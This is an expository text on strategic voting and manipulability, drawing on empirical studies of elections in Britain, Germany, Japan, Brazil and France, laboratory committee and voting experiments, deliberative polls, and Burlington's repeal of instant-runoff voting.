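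### Coordination and regret

One objection to all the rates for groups is that groups this large can hardly ever coordinate. Thousands of strangers would need to know how everyone else would vote, agree on a plan and trust one another to follow it. Some plans also require members to cast different ballots. In the two-round example, some of the group would have to vote for the decoy, but if too many did, the decoy might win.

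Other voters may respond with insincere votes of their own. In the 100-voter example, A's supporters could win the Borda count by ranking B last. If C's 25 supporters expected this, they could rank B first, and B would win by 120 points to A's 115. If B's 35 supporters instead retaliated by ranking A last, C would win with 125 points, although 75 of the 100 voters consider C the worst candidate. Such responses can therefore deter manipulation or make its consequences worse, and the usual rates measure neither effect. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that one could weight opportunities for manipulation by the size of the group, the risk of the plan backfiring or the ease of blocking it.

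De Panafieu and colleagues accept that coordination may be difficult in a large electorate. But they argue, as Durand does, that coalitional manipulability is better understood as a measure of regret after an election. When the Alaskan ballots became public, voters who had ranked Palin first and Begich second could see that their sincere votes had helped to elect Peltola, whom they liked least. They could regret this even if they had been unable to coordinate their votes. Durand thinks such regret could undermine trust in elections.

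This is a good reason to care about manipulability even if nobody manipulates anything. But a rate of regret among sincere voters isn't evidence that politicians or organized groups controlled the result, which was Riker's concern. The regret is also collective, since no Palin supporter could have changed the outcome alone. Regret also depends on what voters can find out. Plurality ballots don't record second choices, so many voters who could have elected someone they preferred may never know it.

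## How many voters vote strategically, and what it changes

Published estimates of strategic voting range from about 3% of voters to about 85%, mainly because researchers count different things. Among voters whose favourite has little chance of winning, estimates of the share who vote for someone else are much closer together, at about 39% in Britain and 35% in Germany. That is enough to change the winner in some districts, but in others a majority that splits its vote between candidates still loses.

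### Strategic voters and insincere ballots

In the earlier example of a plurality election with 100 voters, C's 25 supporters could change the result by switching to B. Suppose all 100 voters are strategic, meaning that they choose whichever ballot gives them the best expected result. If everyone believes that only A and B can win, only C's supporters have a reason to abandon their favourite, so only a quarter of the ballots are insincere even though every voter is strategic. If C had only two supporters, 2% of the ballots would be insincere, although the voters would be just as strategic.

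Using data from a Japanese general election, Kawai and Watanabe estimated in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013) that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. They pointed out that earlier research had not separated strategic voters from insincere ballots. The earlier studies had put strategic voting at 3% to 17%, but they had measured insincere ballots.

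For most purposes, a more useful figure is the share of people with a reason to vote insincerely who do so. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, estimated this share for the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They used a survey in which respondents had rated each party from 0 to 10. For each constituency, they used the actual result and the usual size of forecasting errors to estimate the probability that each pair of candidates would tie for first place. They then combined the ratings with these probabilities to work out which vote would have served each respondent best.

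In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, for example, the Conservative narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat, and the estimated probability of a tie between them was about 8 in 100,000. A Green supporter who rated both the Greens and the Liberal Democrats 10 and the Conservatives 0 could expect to gain about 0.0008 rating points by voting Liberal Democrat. No respondent in the sample could expect to gain much more than that.

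The best vote is less obvious when three candidates are close. In Colne Valley that year, the Conservative won and Labour finished just behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have done best to vote Liberal Democrat, while one who disliked them almost as much as the Conservatives would have done better to vote Labour.

Across the three elections, about a third of respondents could have gained from an insincere vote:

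| | Respondents | Cast the best insincere vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could gain from it | 8,066 | 3,124 | 38.7% |
| Could not gain from it | 16,857 | 586 | 3.5% |
| All | 24,923 | 3,710 | 14.9% |

In the same survey, 15% of all voters voted strategically, as did 39% of those with something to gain by it. Among the tenth of respondents who had most to gain, about half voted insincerely.

Surveys can mislead in other ways. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) describes two opposing biases. Some people falsely say they voted for the winner, which can make a sincere vote look strategic. Others adjust their stated preference to match their vote, which hides a strategic vote. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites research in which survey design changed the estimate of strategic voting by a factor of up to seven.

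Some voters also desert small parties under proportional representation, but the estimated share again varies widely. In France, a party needs 5% of the vote to win any seats in a European election. For *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,046 people recruited through social media and another 1,000 recruited through a survey company about the 2024 election. They asked both groups how they would vote and how they would rank the parties if the ballot allowed it. Between 5% and 29% of voters chose a larger party than the one they ranked first.

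### Evidence from election results

Kawai and Watanabe studied strategic voting by comparing places rather than using surveys. For example, one mostly liberal town might be in a liberal district and another in a conservative one, with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate running in each district. If everyone votes sincerely, the two towns should vote in much the same way. But if liberals in the conservative district think their candidate cannot win, the strategic ones will vote for the centrist. They used systematic differences like this across many districts to learn something about how many voters are strategic.

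This method assumes that people with similar demographic characteristics have similar preferences, and that all voters in a district hold the same beliefs about who can win. It gives a range instead of a single figure because different beliefs can explain the same votes. The estimate that most Japanese voters are strategic is therefore less certain than the estimate that few cast insincere ballots. Most of the voters it classifies as strategic voted the same way sincere voters would have.

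Spenkuch studied German elections, which reveal preferences more directly because voters cast two votes at the same time. The list vote largely determines how many seats each party gets in parliament, so most people have good reason to use it sincerely. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality, so anyone whose favourite has little chance of winning has a reason to choose somebody else.

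Suppose a party's candidate has no chance of winning a district, and the party's share of the list vote is ten points higher in one precinct than in another. The candidate's share should also be about ten points higher there if everyone voted sincerely, and no higher if everyone voted strategically. In the 2005 and 2009 elections, the results implied a difference of about 6.5 points, so roughly 35% of voters whose favourite was out of the running abandoned that candidate. Spenkuch compared precincts within the same district, so a candidate's personal appeal cannot easily explain the result.

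Voters who deserted their favourite party's candidate tended to switch to the candidate of a possible coalition partner. Desertion was also more common when voters had an acceptable alternative, and in elections that people saw as critical. These patterns suggest strategy rather than carelessness. The rates of desertion in Germany and Britain are similar, although one might expect Germans to desert more readily because they can still support their favourite party with the list vote, while the British have only one vote.

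In 2005 a candidate's sudden death delayed the vote in one German district until the results everywhere else were known. A flaw in the seat formula meant that a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes. Spenkuch, in *Please don't vote for me*, calculated that at least 9% of voters in the district behaved strategically.

German voters do not divide neatly into strategic and sincere types, so the 35% figure should not be read as a fixed share of strategic voters. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, tested the theory that people vote only to affect the result and the theory that they get satisfaction from supporting their favourite. Neither could explain the main patterns in the German data. The British survey fits this finding, since the share of voters who deserted their favourite rose steadily with the amount they could gain.

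### One round or two

In Brazil, cities with more than 200,000 registered voters elect their mayors under the two-round system, while smaller cities use plurality. Cities just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in voting there is probably an effect of the voting rule. Fujiwara (2011), in *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and Duverger's law*, found that plurality caused voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two, especially in close elections. Differences in the number of candidates did not explain this.

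Fujiwara's design does not depend on what voters tell an interviewer, so it is strong evidence that the rule changes behaviour. But it measures only the difference between the rules, and voters in a two-round election can also be strategic, because a vote for someone who cannot reach the second round may be wasted. Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, in *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, surveyed Brazilians about the 2018 presidential election, which had thirteen first-round candidates. They found that people deserted weak candidates for stronger ones at about the same rate that other researchers have found in single-round elections.

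Another strategy in two-round elections is to vote for a weak opponent in the first round so that one's favourite has an easier second round. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, note that André Blais looked for such votes in surveys of France's 2002 presidential election and found none, although he found voters deserting weak candidates. Durand's estimate of how easily a group could overturn a two-round election assumed that voters would help a weak opponent into the second round. If real voters rarely do that, two-round elections are harder to overturn in practice than Durand estimated.

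### A third candidate in the second round

In French parliamentary elections, more than two candidates can reach the second round, which is decided by plurality. The top two qualify automatically. Any other candidate qualifies with first-round votes from at least 12.5% of registered voters. Pons and Tricaud compared districts where the third-placed candidate barely reached this threshold with districts where that candidate narrowly missed it. Their data cover 7,257 contests in parliamentary elections since 1978 and two rounds of local elections.

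When a third candidate ran, the share of registered voters who chose any candidate rose by 7.8 percentage points, and the combined share of the top two fell by 6.9 points. Nearly half of the third candidate's votes therefore came from people who would otherwise have chosen one of the top two, and the rest came from people who would have abstained or cast a blank or spoilt ballot.

Pons and Tricaud then looked at contests in which the third candidate stood clearly to the left or right of both leaders and had little chance of overtaking either. In 19.2% of these, the third candidate's presence caused the ideologically closer leader to lose. That leader would have beaten the other in a two-way contest, and most probably the third candidate as well, and so was the likely Condorcet winner of the second round. Voters had seen the first-round results a week earlier, so many of the third candidate's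 supporters must have known that their favourite could hardly win, but they voted for that candidate anyway.

The 19.2% applies only to contests in which the third candidate passed the threshold, about 17% of the contests. But where the problem arises, it is serious, and it happens because too few voters vote strategically.

Parties can prevent such defeats by withdrawing a candidate. Third candidates from the same political camp as one of the leaders usually withdrew under party agreements, while those from a different camp rarely did. In a policy note on the study, the French research institute IPP (2019) called on ideologically similar parties to agree on fewer candidates. But such agreements leave some loyal supporters with nobody they are willing to vote for.

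### France in 2024

In July 2024, roughly 210 left-wing and centrist candidates withdrew from the runoffs in France's legislative elections to avoid splitting the vote against the far-right National Rally, DW (2024) reported. National Rally and its allies had won about a third of the vote in the first round. A third candidate needed votes from 12.5% of registered voters to reach the runoff, which was a smaller share of the votes cast than in 2022 because turnout was much higher. According to Verfassungsblog's *France's Legislative Elections and the Uncertain Path to 2027*, that share was about 18% in most districts, compared with more than 25% in 2022. Three candidates qualified in 306 districts, up from eight in 2022.

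National Rally and its allies had already won 39 seats outright and were leading in 258 of the 501 undecided districts, according to Gulf News' *How the far right went from 1st to 3rd in France's election*. If they had won every district where they led, they would have had 297 seats, eight more than a majority required. They finished with 142, behind the left-wing alliance with 187 and the centrists with 159.

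The withdrawals do not account for the whole 155-seat difference. Without them, National Rally would still have lost some contests that already had only two candidates, and in other districts voters might have united behind its stronger opponent even if the weaker one had stayed. In *The Geometry of Alliances*, a student project at ETH Zürich, Omont (2026) tried to predict the second round from the first. In one version, every eliminated party's votes went to the nearest remaining candidate on a left–right scale, which gave National Rally all the centrist votes wherever its only opponent was from the left. Even with the transfers most favourable to National Rally, Omont projected 201 seats for its bloc, 88 short of a majority.

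The left–right rule picked the wrong winner in about 29% of districts, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that National Rally would have won dozens more seats if centrist voters had been unwilling to support the left. It does not show how many further seats the party would have won without the withdrawals, because the calculation redistributes votes only among the candidates who stood in the second round.

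Voters do not always vote as party leaders want. *Saddlepoint Monte Carlo and its Application to Exact Ecological Inference* (2024) uses totals from about 60,000 polling stations to estimate how people changed their votes between the rounds of French presidential elections. In 2007 the centrist François Bayrou came third and did not tell his supporters how to vote in the second round. About 49% of them voted for Nicolas Sarkozy, 36% for Ségolène Royal, and 15% for neither. In 2022 the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon urged his supporters not to vote for the far right, and in the Paris region fewer than 1% did. But the share who voted for Emmanuel Macron ranged from 53% in the city of Paris to 24% in the department of Yvelines, and almost all the others abstained or spoiled their ballots.

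Strategic voting is harder to identify where no candidates withdraw. Between Canada's 2021 and April 2025 elections, the left-wing New Democrats fell from about 18% of the vote to 6%, while the Liberals rose from about 33% to 44%. Some New Democrat supporters probably switched to keep the Conservatives out. But the Liberals had just changed their leader, and a trade conflict with the United States dominated the campaign, so others may have come to prefer the Liberals.

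In Britain's July 2024 election, the Liberal Democrats won 72 seats with about 12% of the vote, up from 11 seats with almost the same share in 2019. Labour supporters who voted Liberal Democrat to defeat a local Conservative may have contributed to this gain. The Conservative vote also collapsed, and the Conservatives would have lost many of these seats even without strategic voting. National totals cannot show how many seats each cause changed.

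### Does strategy improve the result?

Spenkuch estimated that about one in ten German districts would have had a different winner if everyone had voted sincerely. The gains and losses partly cancelled out across the country, so the effect on each party's seat total was modest. The effect on seat totals was larger in Japan. In a 2010 draft of *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4% to 5.5% of voters cast insincere ballots. With sincere voting, one party would have gained 17 to 40 of the 175 seats they studied, and another would have lost 20 to 45. The estimates in the published version differ somewhat. A small share of insincere votes can change many seats because winning margins are often narrow.

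These figures do not reveal whether strategic voting helped or hurt the Condorcet winners in those districts. In principle it can do either. Suppose that 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38 | A > C > B |
| 34 | B > C > A |
| 18 | C > B > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 62 to 38 and B by 66 to 34. A is the Condorcet loser. Under plurality, the winner depends on who voters think can win:

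| What voters do | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote sincerely | 38 | 34 | 28 | A |
| Choose between A and B | 48 | 52 | 0 | B |
| Choose between A and C | 38 | 0 | 62 | C |
| Choose between B and C | 0 | 34 | 66 | C |

Strategic voting defeats A in every case. In general, if all voters choose between the same two candidates, the Condorcet loser cannot win, because that candidate would lose to any single opponent. But the Condorcet winner wins only if voters consider that candidate a serious contender. If they conclude from first choices that C is hopeless, they elect B, although two-thirds of them prefer C. C then receives no votes, which confirms their belief.

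Riker could fairly cite this example, because the winner depends on what voters expect even though their preferences contain no cycle. But the example exaggerates the danger by assuming that everyone votes strategically. If only about a third of the voters with a reason to desert C did so, C would keep most of those 28 votes and A would win, as under sincere voting.

A few votes can influence which candidates look like contenders. In *The Runner-Up Effect*, Anagol and Fujiwara (2014) compared candidates who narrowly came second with candidates who narrowly came third in plurality elections in Brazil, India and Canada. The two groups had almost equal support, but those who came second were substantially more likely to run in the next election and to win it. One possible reason is that strategic voters unite behind the previous runner-up. Politicians may also use the ranking as a rule of thumb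 when deciding whom to back.

The best direct evidence about whether strategy helps comes from the French contests with three candidates, where more strategic voting would often have elected the likely Condorcet winner. The withdrawals of 2024 are harder to judge. Where only two candidates remained, the winner had the support of a majority of those who chose between them, which a three-way contest would not have guaranteed. But some of the centrists who came third and withdrew may, like C, have been preferred by majorities to both the left-wing candidate and the National Rally candidate. In those districts, the withdrawal could have kept out not only the National Rally candidate, whom most voters opposed, but also the centrist, whom most could have accepted.

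### Who votes strategically

If some groups are better than others at voting strategically, they will have more influence with the same number of votes. In Britain, Eggers and Vivyan found such differences by age and income. Among people who could gain from an insincere vote, 41% of those aged 60 or over cast one, compared with 32% of those under 30. The figures were 43% for the highest-income third of respondents and 37% for the lowest-income third. Education made little difference. The age gap was fairly stable across the three elections, while the income gap varied more.

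These gaps matter much less than differences in turnout. Eggers and Vivyan counted a vote as wasted if the voter was sincere when an insincere vote would have been better, or the reverse. Young people wasted their votes about 3 percentage points more often than old people, and poorer people about 2 points more often than richer people. In 2015 the corresponding gaps in turnout were about 34 and 14 points. The gaps in wasted votes also favor older and richer people, so strategic voting slightly increases the advantage they already get from turnout.

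Better information does not seem to explain the gaps. They persisted when Eggers and Vivyan controlled for political knowledge and whether respondents had correctly predicted the local winner. Part of the age gap reflects different views about what a vote is for. Older people were more likely to think that voting for a small party wastes a vote, and less likely to think that people should support their favourite even if it cannot win. A young person who votes Green to help the party grow may be deliberately giving up some influence over the present election.

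Eggers and Nowacki found that IRV rewards strategic voting less than plurality does. A rule that rewards it less would reduce the effect of these differences.

Differences in strategic voting between political camps could matter more than those between age groups, because they can decide a close national election. Eggers and Vivyan suggest that the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 might have gone the other way if left-leaning voters had been more strategic or right-leaning voters less so. In their British data, 41% of people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives voted insincerely when it could help them, compared with 37% of those who preferred the Conservatives.

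## Laboratory experiments and deliberative polls

Researchers who study strategic voting in real elections have to infer what voters prefer. In a laboratory, they can set those preferences by paying participants different amounts depending on which option wins. They then know whether there is a Condorcet winner and whether each vote is sincere. But most laboratory groups are small, and the participants usually have nothing at stake except the money.

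### Committees with and without a Condorcet winner

According to the chaos theorem, when no policy in a two-dimensional space beats all the others, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any policy. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott tested whether this happens in committees in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). As Palfrey (2005) explains in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, they formed 65 five-person committees and had each choose a point on a grid. Every member had a favourite point and earned less the further the committee's choice was from it. Each committee started at a point that paid everyone badly. Members could propose other points and vote on them until a majority agreed to stop.

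Fiorina and Plott used three sets of preferences, two of which had a Condorcet winner. Few committees chose exactly the Condorcet winner, but most chose a point near it, and it predicted their choices better than any rival theory did. For the third set, they moved one member's favourite point slightly, which left no Condorcet winner. The committees' choices still clustered in much the same way. Choices were more scattered when the payments were small.

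This is good evidence against chaos, but the preferences without a Condorcet winner were very close to having one. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Sened and colleagues tested Miller's prediction that majority rule should lead to the uncovered set. Groups of 5 and 35 people overwhelmingly chose points in or near that set, and when preferences changed, their choices moved with it. Within the set, however, majorities kept replacing one proposal with another. Riker's claim that the result can depend on when the voting stops therefore still holds, but only within a limited range of policies.

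A Condorcet winner may also attract committees less strongly than the 1978 results suggest. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of the original sets of preferences but had each committee make several decisions. Over time, the committees' choices moved away from the Condorcet winner. Their behaviour did not differ noticeably according to whether a Condorcet winner existed.

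Committees also miss a Condorcet winner more often when they choose from a list or vote on a package in parts. McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting*, asked groups of five to decide which of five bills to pass. Passing only bills C and E was the Condorcet winner. But two members could gain by trading votes on A and B:

| Member | Payoff if A passes | Payoff if B passes | Both |
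|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| 2 | −2 | +10 | +8 |
| 3 | +4 | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

If members 1 and 2 support both bills, A passes with the help of member 3 and B with the help of member 4. Three of the five members are then worse off than if both bills had failed. With these payoffs, only two of seven committees chose the Condorcet winner. When McKelvey and Ordeshook gave other groups the same preferences but made them choose one complete package from a list of 26, all seven groups chose the Condorcet winner.

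In another of their experiments, with 14 options, groups chose the Condorcet winner in 18 of 30 trials. In the other 12, they chose an option from a six-way cycle just below it. The most common of these choices was hard to defeat because only two options could beat it, and both needed the support of the same three members. Some committees also care about fairness. Palfrey describes an experiment by Eavey and Miller in which eight of ten committees rejected the Condorcet winner in favor of a fairer outcome that gave something to everyone.

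These results apply more to legislatures than to mass elections, because ordinary voters cannot talk to the whole electorate or propose amendments. Experiments with two competing candidates are closer to mass elections. Palfrey reports that when candidates could choose their positions, they moved towards the Condorcet winner over a series of elections. On a single left–right line, this happened even when the candidates knew nothing about voters' preferences and most voters could learn about the candidates only from polls and endorsements. With two dimensions and equally little information, only about half the candidates reached the Condorcet winner. The candidates in these experiments cared only about winning, so real politicians with strong convictions may move less.

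### Seeing through an agenda

In the three-voter cycle that opened the discussion of Arrow's theorem, if everyone votes sincerely, C wins when A faces B first and the winner faces C. Voter 1, who ranks A > B > C, helps A win the first vote and ends up with C, their last choice. Voter 1 could have made B the final winner by voting for B in the first vote. A chair who wants C and expects sincere votes should put C last, but this fails if voter 1 looks ahead. If all three voters look ahead, the chair can still get C by having B face C first and the winner face A. So when there is a cycle, strategic voting changes which agenda the chair needs but doesn't take away the chair's power.

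Most participants in agenda experiments did not look ahead to later votes. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) summarizes three of these studies. Plott and Levine, who had manipulated the flying club's decision, found that people in a committee that met once mostly voted for the option they preferred at each stage. Eckel and Holt found that people voted more strategically when they repeated the task and knew one another's preferences, though still less than expected. Herzberg and Wilson varied the length of the agenda and found that most votes were sincere and that longer agendas did not steadily reduce strategic voting.

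This supports Riker's belief that someone who controls an agenda can exploit others who vote sincerely. But Palfrey reports that when agenda setters could make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, they usually left the other members more than theory predicted. Voters in a mass election rarely face a series of votes arranged by one person. A primary followed by a general election has a similar structure, but no chair chooses the order to suit a known set of preferences.

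### A divided majority

Laboratory elections can show how well voters coordinate when everyone knows what is at stake. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, formed groups of 14 voters with these payoffs:

| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
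| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue is the Condorcet loser because eight of the 14 voters prefer both Orange and Green to it. But if everyone votes sincerely under plurality, Blue wins with 6 votes to 4 each for Orange and Green. Orange's and Green's supporters can prevent this by uniting behind one of them, although nothing in their preferences suggests which.

According to Palfrey, in an earlier experiment with a similarly divided majority, the Condorcet loser won 90% of the plurality elections without polls and 33% of those with polls. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, found that the winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot. Palfrey thinks ballot order had too little effect to change the results. Past results also helped voters unite. Many people were therefore willing to abandon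 their favourite, but they needed a public signal to know whom to support instead.

The later experiment compared plurality with approval voting and the Borda count. Blue lost more often under the two alternatives, but they tended to produce close three-way races, and Blue sometimes won under every rule. The Borda count can elect Blue because Orange's and Green's supporters have a reason to rank each other's candidate last. Suppose Blue's supporters split their second places evenly between Orange and Green. If everyone votes sincerely, Orange and Green get 15 points each and Blue gets 12. But if two of Orange's supporters and two of Green's insincerely rank Blue second, Blue wins with 16 points, and Orange and Green get 13 each.

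Real voters know much less about one another than these 14 people did, and few can expect to cast a decisive vote. The effect of polls probably applies to real elections better than the percentages do. In the French runoffs with three candidates, voters had the widely publicized first-round results to guide them, and many still failed to unite.

### A centrist under four rules

Van der Straeten and colleagues used larger groups, of 21 or 63 people, and five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. The voters were spread evenly along the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. The candidate at 10 was therefore always the Condorcet winner. The results were:

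| Rule | Elections | Centrist won | A moderate at 6 or 14 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49% | 51% |
| Two-round system | 92 | 54% | 45% |
| Approval voting | 24 | 79% | 21% |
| IRV | 16 | 0% | 100% |

The "center squeeze" that defeated Begich in Alaska also kept IRV from ever electing the Condorcet winner, the centrist. In a group of 21, only three voters were closest to the centrist, and two more were equally close to the centrist and a moderate. Each extreme candidate had four natural supporters, whose votes went to the neighbouring moderate when the extremist was eliminated. The centrist could therefore survive the early rounds and still finish behind both moderates.

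IRV rarely fails like this in real elections. The experiment repeated one arrangement of candidates that is particularly bad for a centrist, so it is better evidence of how people vote than of how often IRV fails. Under plurality and approval voting, participants mostly voted as a strategic voter would. Under the two-round system, they followed simpler rules of thumb. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that participants voted sincerely under IRV, where the best strategy is very hard to work out.

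### Rules of thumb under IRV

Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, reached a different conclusion about IRV. They gave 104 people in Quebec City and Montréal a series of elections with three or four candidates. In each one, the other three voters were computers whose ballots the participant saw before voting. Participants had to pass a test on how each rule worked, and could earn 40 dollars if their favourite won, 30 for their second choice, 20 for their third and 10 for their fourth. Everyone voted under both IRV and the Borda count. The categories in this table overlap:

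| Type of ballot | IRV | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| First and second choices swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Closest to the three computers' ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Even the 35.4% overstates how many voters worked out the best ballot under IRV, because voters cast the same ballots 34.4% of the time in elections where those ballots were not best. Under the Borda count, the equivalent figure was only 20.4%. Random voting would have produced about 10% sincere ballots, so voters did not commonly cope with difficulty by voting sincerely either.

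Swapping the top two candidates could lower a participant's average payment. In one election, the participant ranked A > B > C and the computers' ballots were B > A > C, C > A > B and C > A > B. Dellis and Kröger broke ties at random. Under IRV, a sincere ballot gave A a 25% chance of winning, B 25% and C 50%, for an average payment of $27.50. Swapping A and B eliminated A immediately and left B and C tied, which reduced the average to $25. The sincere ballot was the only best ballot under both IRV and the Borda count. Under IRV, 22% of participants cast it and 36% swapped A and B, while 55% cast it under the Borda count.

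The swap resembles deserting a weak favourite under plurality, which Canadian elections use, so some participants may have applied a familiar strategy to an unfamiliar rule. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, since Dellis and Kröger note that participants in the earlier experiment reversed an average of one pair of candidates on their IRV ballots.

If many voters behave like this in real elections, ranked ballots are a less accurate record of preferences than researchers assume when they study cycles and voting rules. But the experiment was designed to make every vote decisive, and participants saw exactly how the others had voted. Both features gave them much more reason to vote strategically than someone ranking candidates in a city election has, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often such voters swap their top two. It does show that people can vote insincerely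 even when strategy is difficult.

### Discussion before the vote

Deliberative polls study people's own opinions rather than preferences assigned by researchers. The organizers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with neutral moderators, and question competing experts. At the end, they answer the original interview questions again.

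Supporters of deliberation have argued that discussion can prevent majority cycles without making people agree on what to do. It may be enough for them to agree on what they disagree about. For example, people discussing electricity might come to see coal, gas and wind as points on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. If each person then ranks the options by how close they are to the point he or she likes best on that line, their preferences are single-peaked.

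List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this using nine deliberative polls that covered 13 issues. For each issue, they tried every way of ordering the options along a line and measured the largest share of people whose rankings were single-peaked on any one ordering. With three options, a ranking fails to be single-peaked only if it puts the middle option last. The best ordering therefore has in the middle the option that the fewest people rank last, and the measure equals the share of people who don't rank that option last. Without ties, the measure cannot fall below 67% for three options, 33% for four or 13% for five.

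Because these minimums differ, List and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, on which 0 is the minimum and 100 means that everyone fits. The averages were:

| How much public attention the issue had received | Issues | Share before | Share after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | 63% | 23 | 44 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% | 14 | 29 |
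| A lot | 3 | 75% | 74% | 27 | 25 |

The average increase across all 13 issues was 10 percentage points. The largest, from 52% to 80%, was on sharing property-tax revenue between towns around New Haven, Connecticut. An experiment within that poll suggests that discussion caused the increase. Half the participants discussed taxes first and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the increase came during the discussion of taxes.

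On nine of the 13 issues, people's first choices became more divided, so the increase in single-peakedness did not simply reflect growing agreement. The increase was 15 points among participants who answered more factual questions correctly at the end and 5 points among the others. List and colleagues see this difference as a sign that people were learning rather than copying politicians they liked.

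### Whether deliberation prevents cycles

All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so deliberation did not remove any cycles. List and colleagues argue from simulations that cycles are less likely in groups closer to single-peakedness. This could matter for a committee, but in a large electorate even a slight tendency toward single-peakedness can make cycles very unlikely, so discussion may have little risk left to reduce.

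The lack of any increase on the best-known issues, such as the future of the British monarchy, also matters for national elections, which receive a lot of attention. List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed these issues enough. But the adjusted scores started at only 27 out of 100, barely above those for little-known issues, so they had plenty of room to rise. Riker had predicted that discussion would give voters a common view of a political dimension only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, which is true but offers little reassurance about elections.

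Participants choose whether to attend, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing electricity are probably not typical. Self-selection cannot explain why the same people's rankings changed, but it limits what we can infer about everyone else. In the Australian poll before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the Condorcet winner among participants changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. Among people in the original sample who did not attend, it remained a directly elected president. Even though a deliberative poll may show what voters would think after a weekend of discussion, an election has to count the views they hold without it.

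The organizers could also have influenced the result by choosing the options and writing the briefing materials. The New Haven tax options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so their wording already suggested ordering them along a line. Better-informed participants may have both learned facts and absorbed the organizers' ordering of the options. Comparing the two knowledge groups cannot separate these effects.

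However, the organizers don't seem to have imposed one particular line in Texas, where five polls asked about nearly the same four electricity policies. After discussion, the line that fitted best was different in different polls:

- fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying power elsewhere (two polls)
- renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying power elsewhere (two polls)
- fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying power elsewhere (one poll)

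This is evidence that no single view was imposed on participants, but it also makes it less likely that they discovered one natural way to see the issue. In each of the five polls, 31% to 48% of participants still had rankings that did not fit the best line.

Some philosophers object that even voluntary agreement on a dimension is too much to expect of a diverse society. Someone who cares mainly about jobs may have good reasons for a ranking that doesn't fit on a line from cheap to clean. If discussion persuades them to drop that concern, the group moves closer to single-peakedness but may also lose a legitimate point of view.

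## Whether voters accept a winner another rule would have rejected

In one sense, a result is legitimate if the public accepts it, including those who voted for losing candidates. Whether the winner has a right to govern is a separate question. After the Condorcet winner lost under IRV in Burlington and Alaska, Burlington repealed the rule within a year, while Alaskans have twice voted to keep it. In both places, the repeal campaigns mostly complained about things other than the Condorcet winner's loss. In the best experiments on acceptance, which concern American presidents, losing the popular vote reduces a winner's perceived legitimacy about as much as belonging to the party the respondent opposes.

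### Burlington

Burlington voted 3,972 to 3,669 to repeal IRV in March 2010, a year after Bob Kiss won a second term as mayor. *Burlington VT repeals Instant Runoff Voting* (Briggs, 2010) reported a turnout of 23%. Five of the seven wards voted to keep the system, but the other two backed repeal by a combined 2,209 to 1,043. According to Sightline, a think tank that favours ranked ballots, Kurt Wright had won those two wards in 2009. Wright, a Republican, had led on first choices but lost to Kiss in the final round.

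The repeal campaign was largely about Kiss. Its slogans included "If you don't like Bob Kiss, vote against IRV" and "Keep Counting 'Til Bob win". His administration was in trouble over the city-owned Burlington Telecom, and the city council president thought voters cared far more about that than about IRV. Wright called the repeal "a clear rebuke to the Kiss administration". Sightline points out that more people had preferred Wright to Kiss in 2009 than voted for repeal, so Wright's supporters alone could have passed it. The ward results fit this explanation, but they cannot show how individuals voted.

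Some people did object that IRV had rejected Andy Montroll, the Condorcet winner. On the web page *IRV Failure In The Real World* (2009), a voting-theory enthusiast who had analysed the ballots complained that IRV had "elected the wrong person". Bristow-Johnson (2023) was still making this argument to state legislators 14 years later, in *The Performance of Ranked Choice Voting in Burlington, Vermont*.

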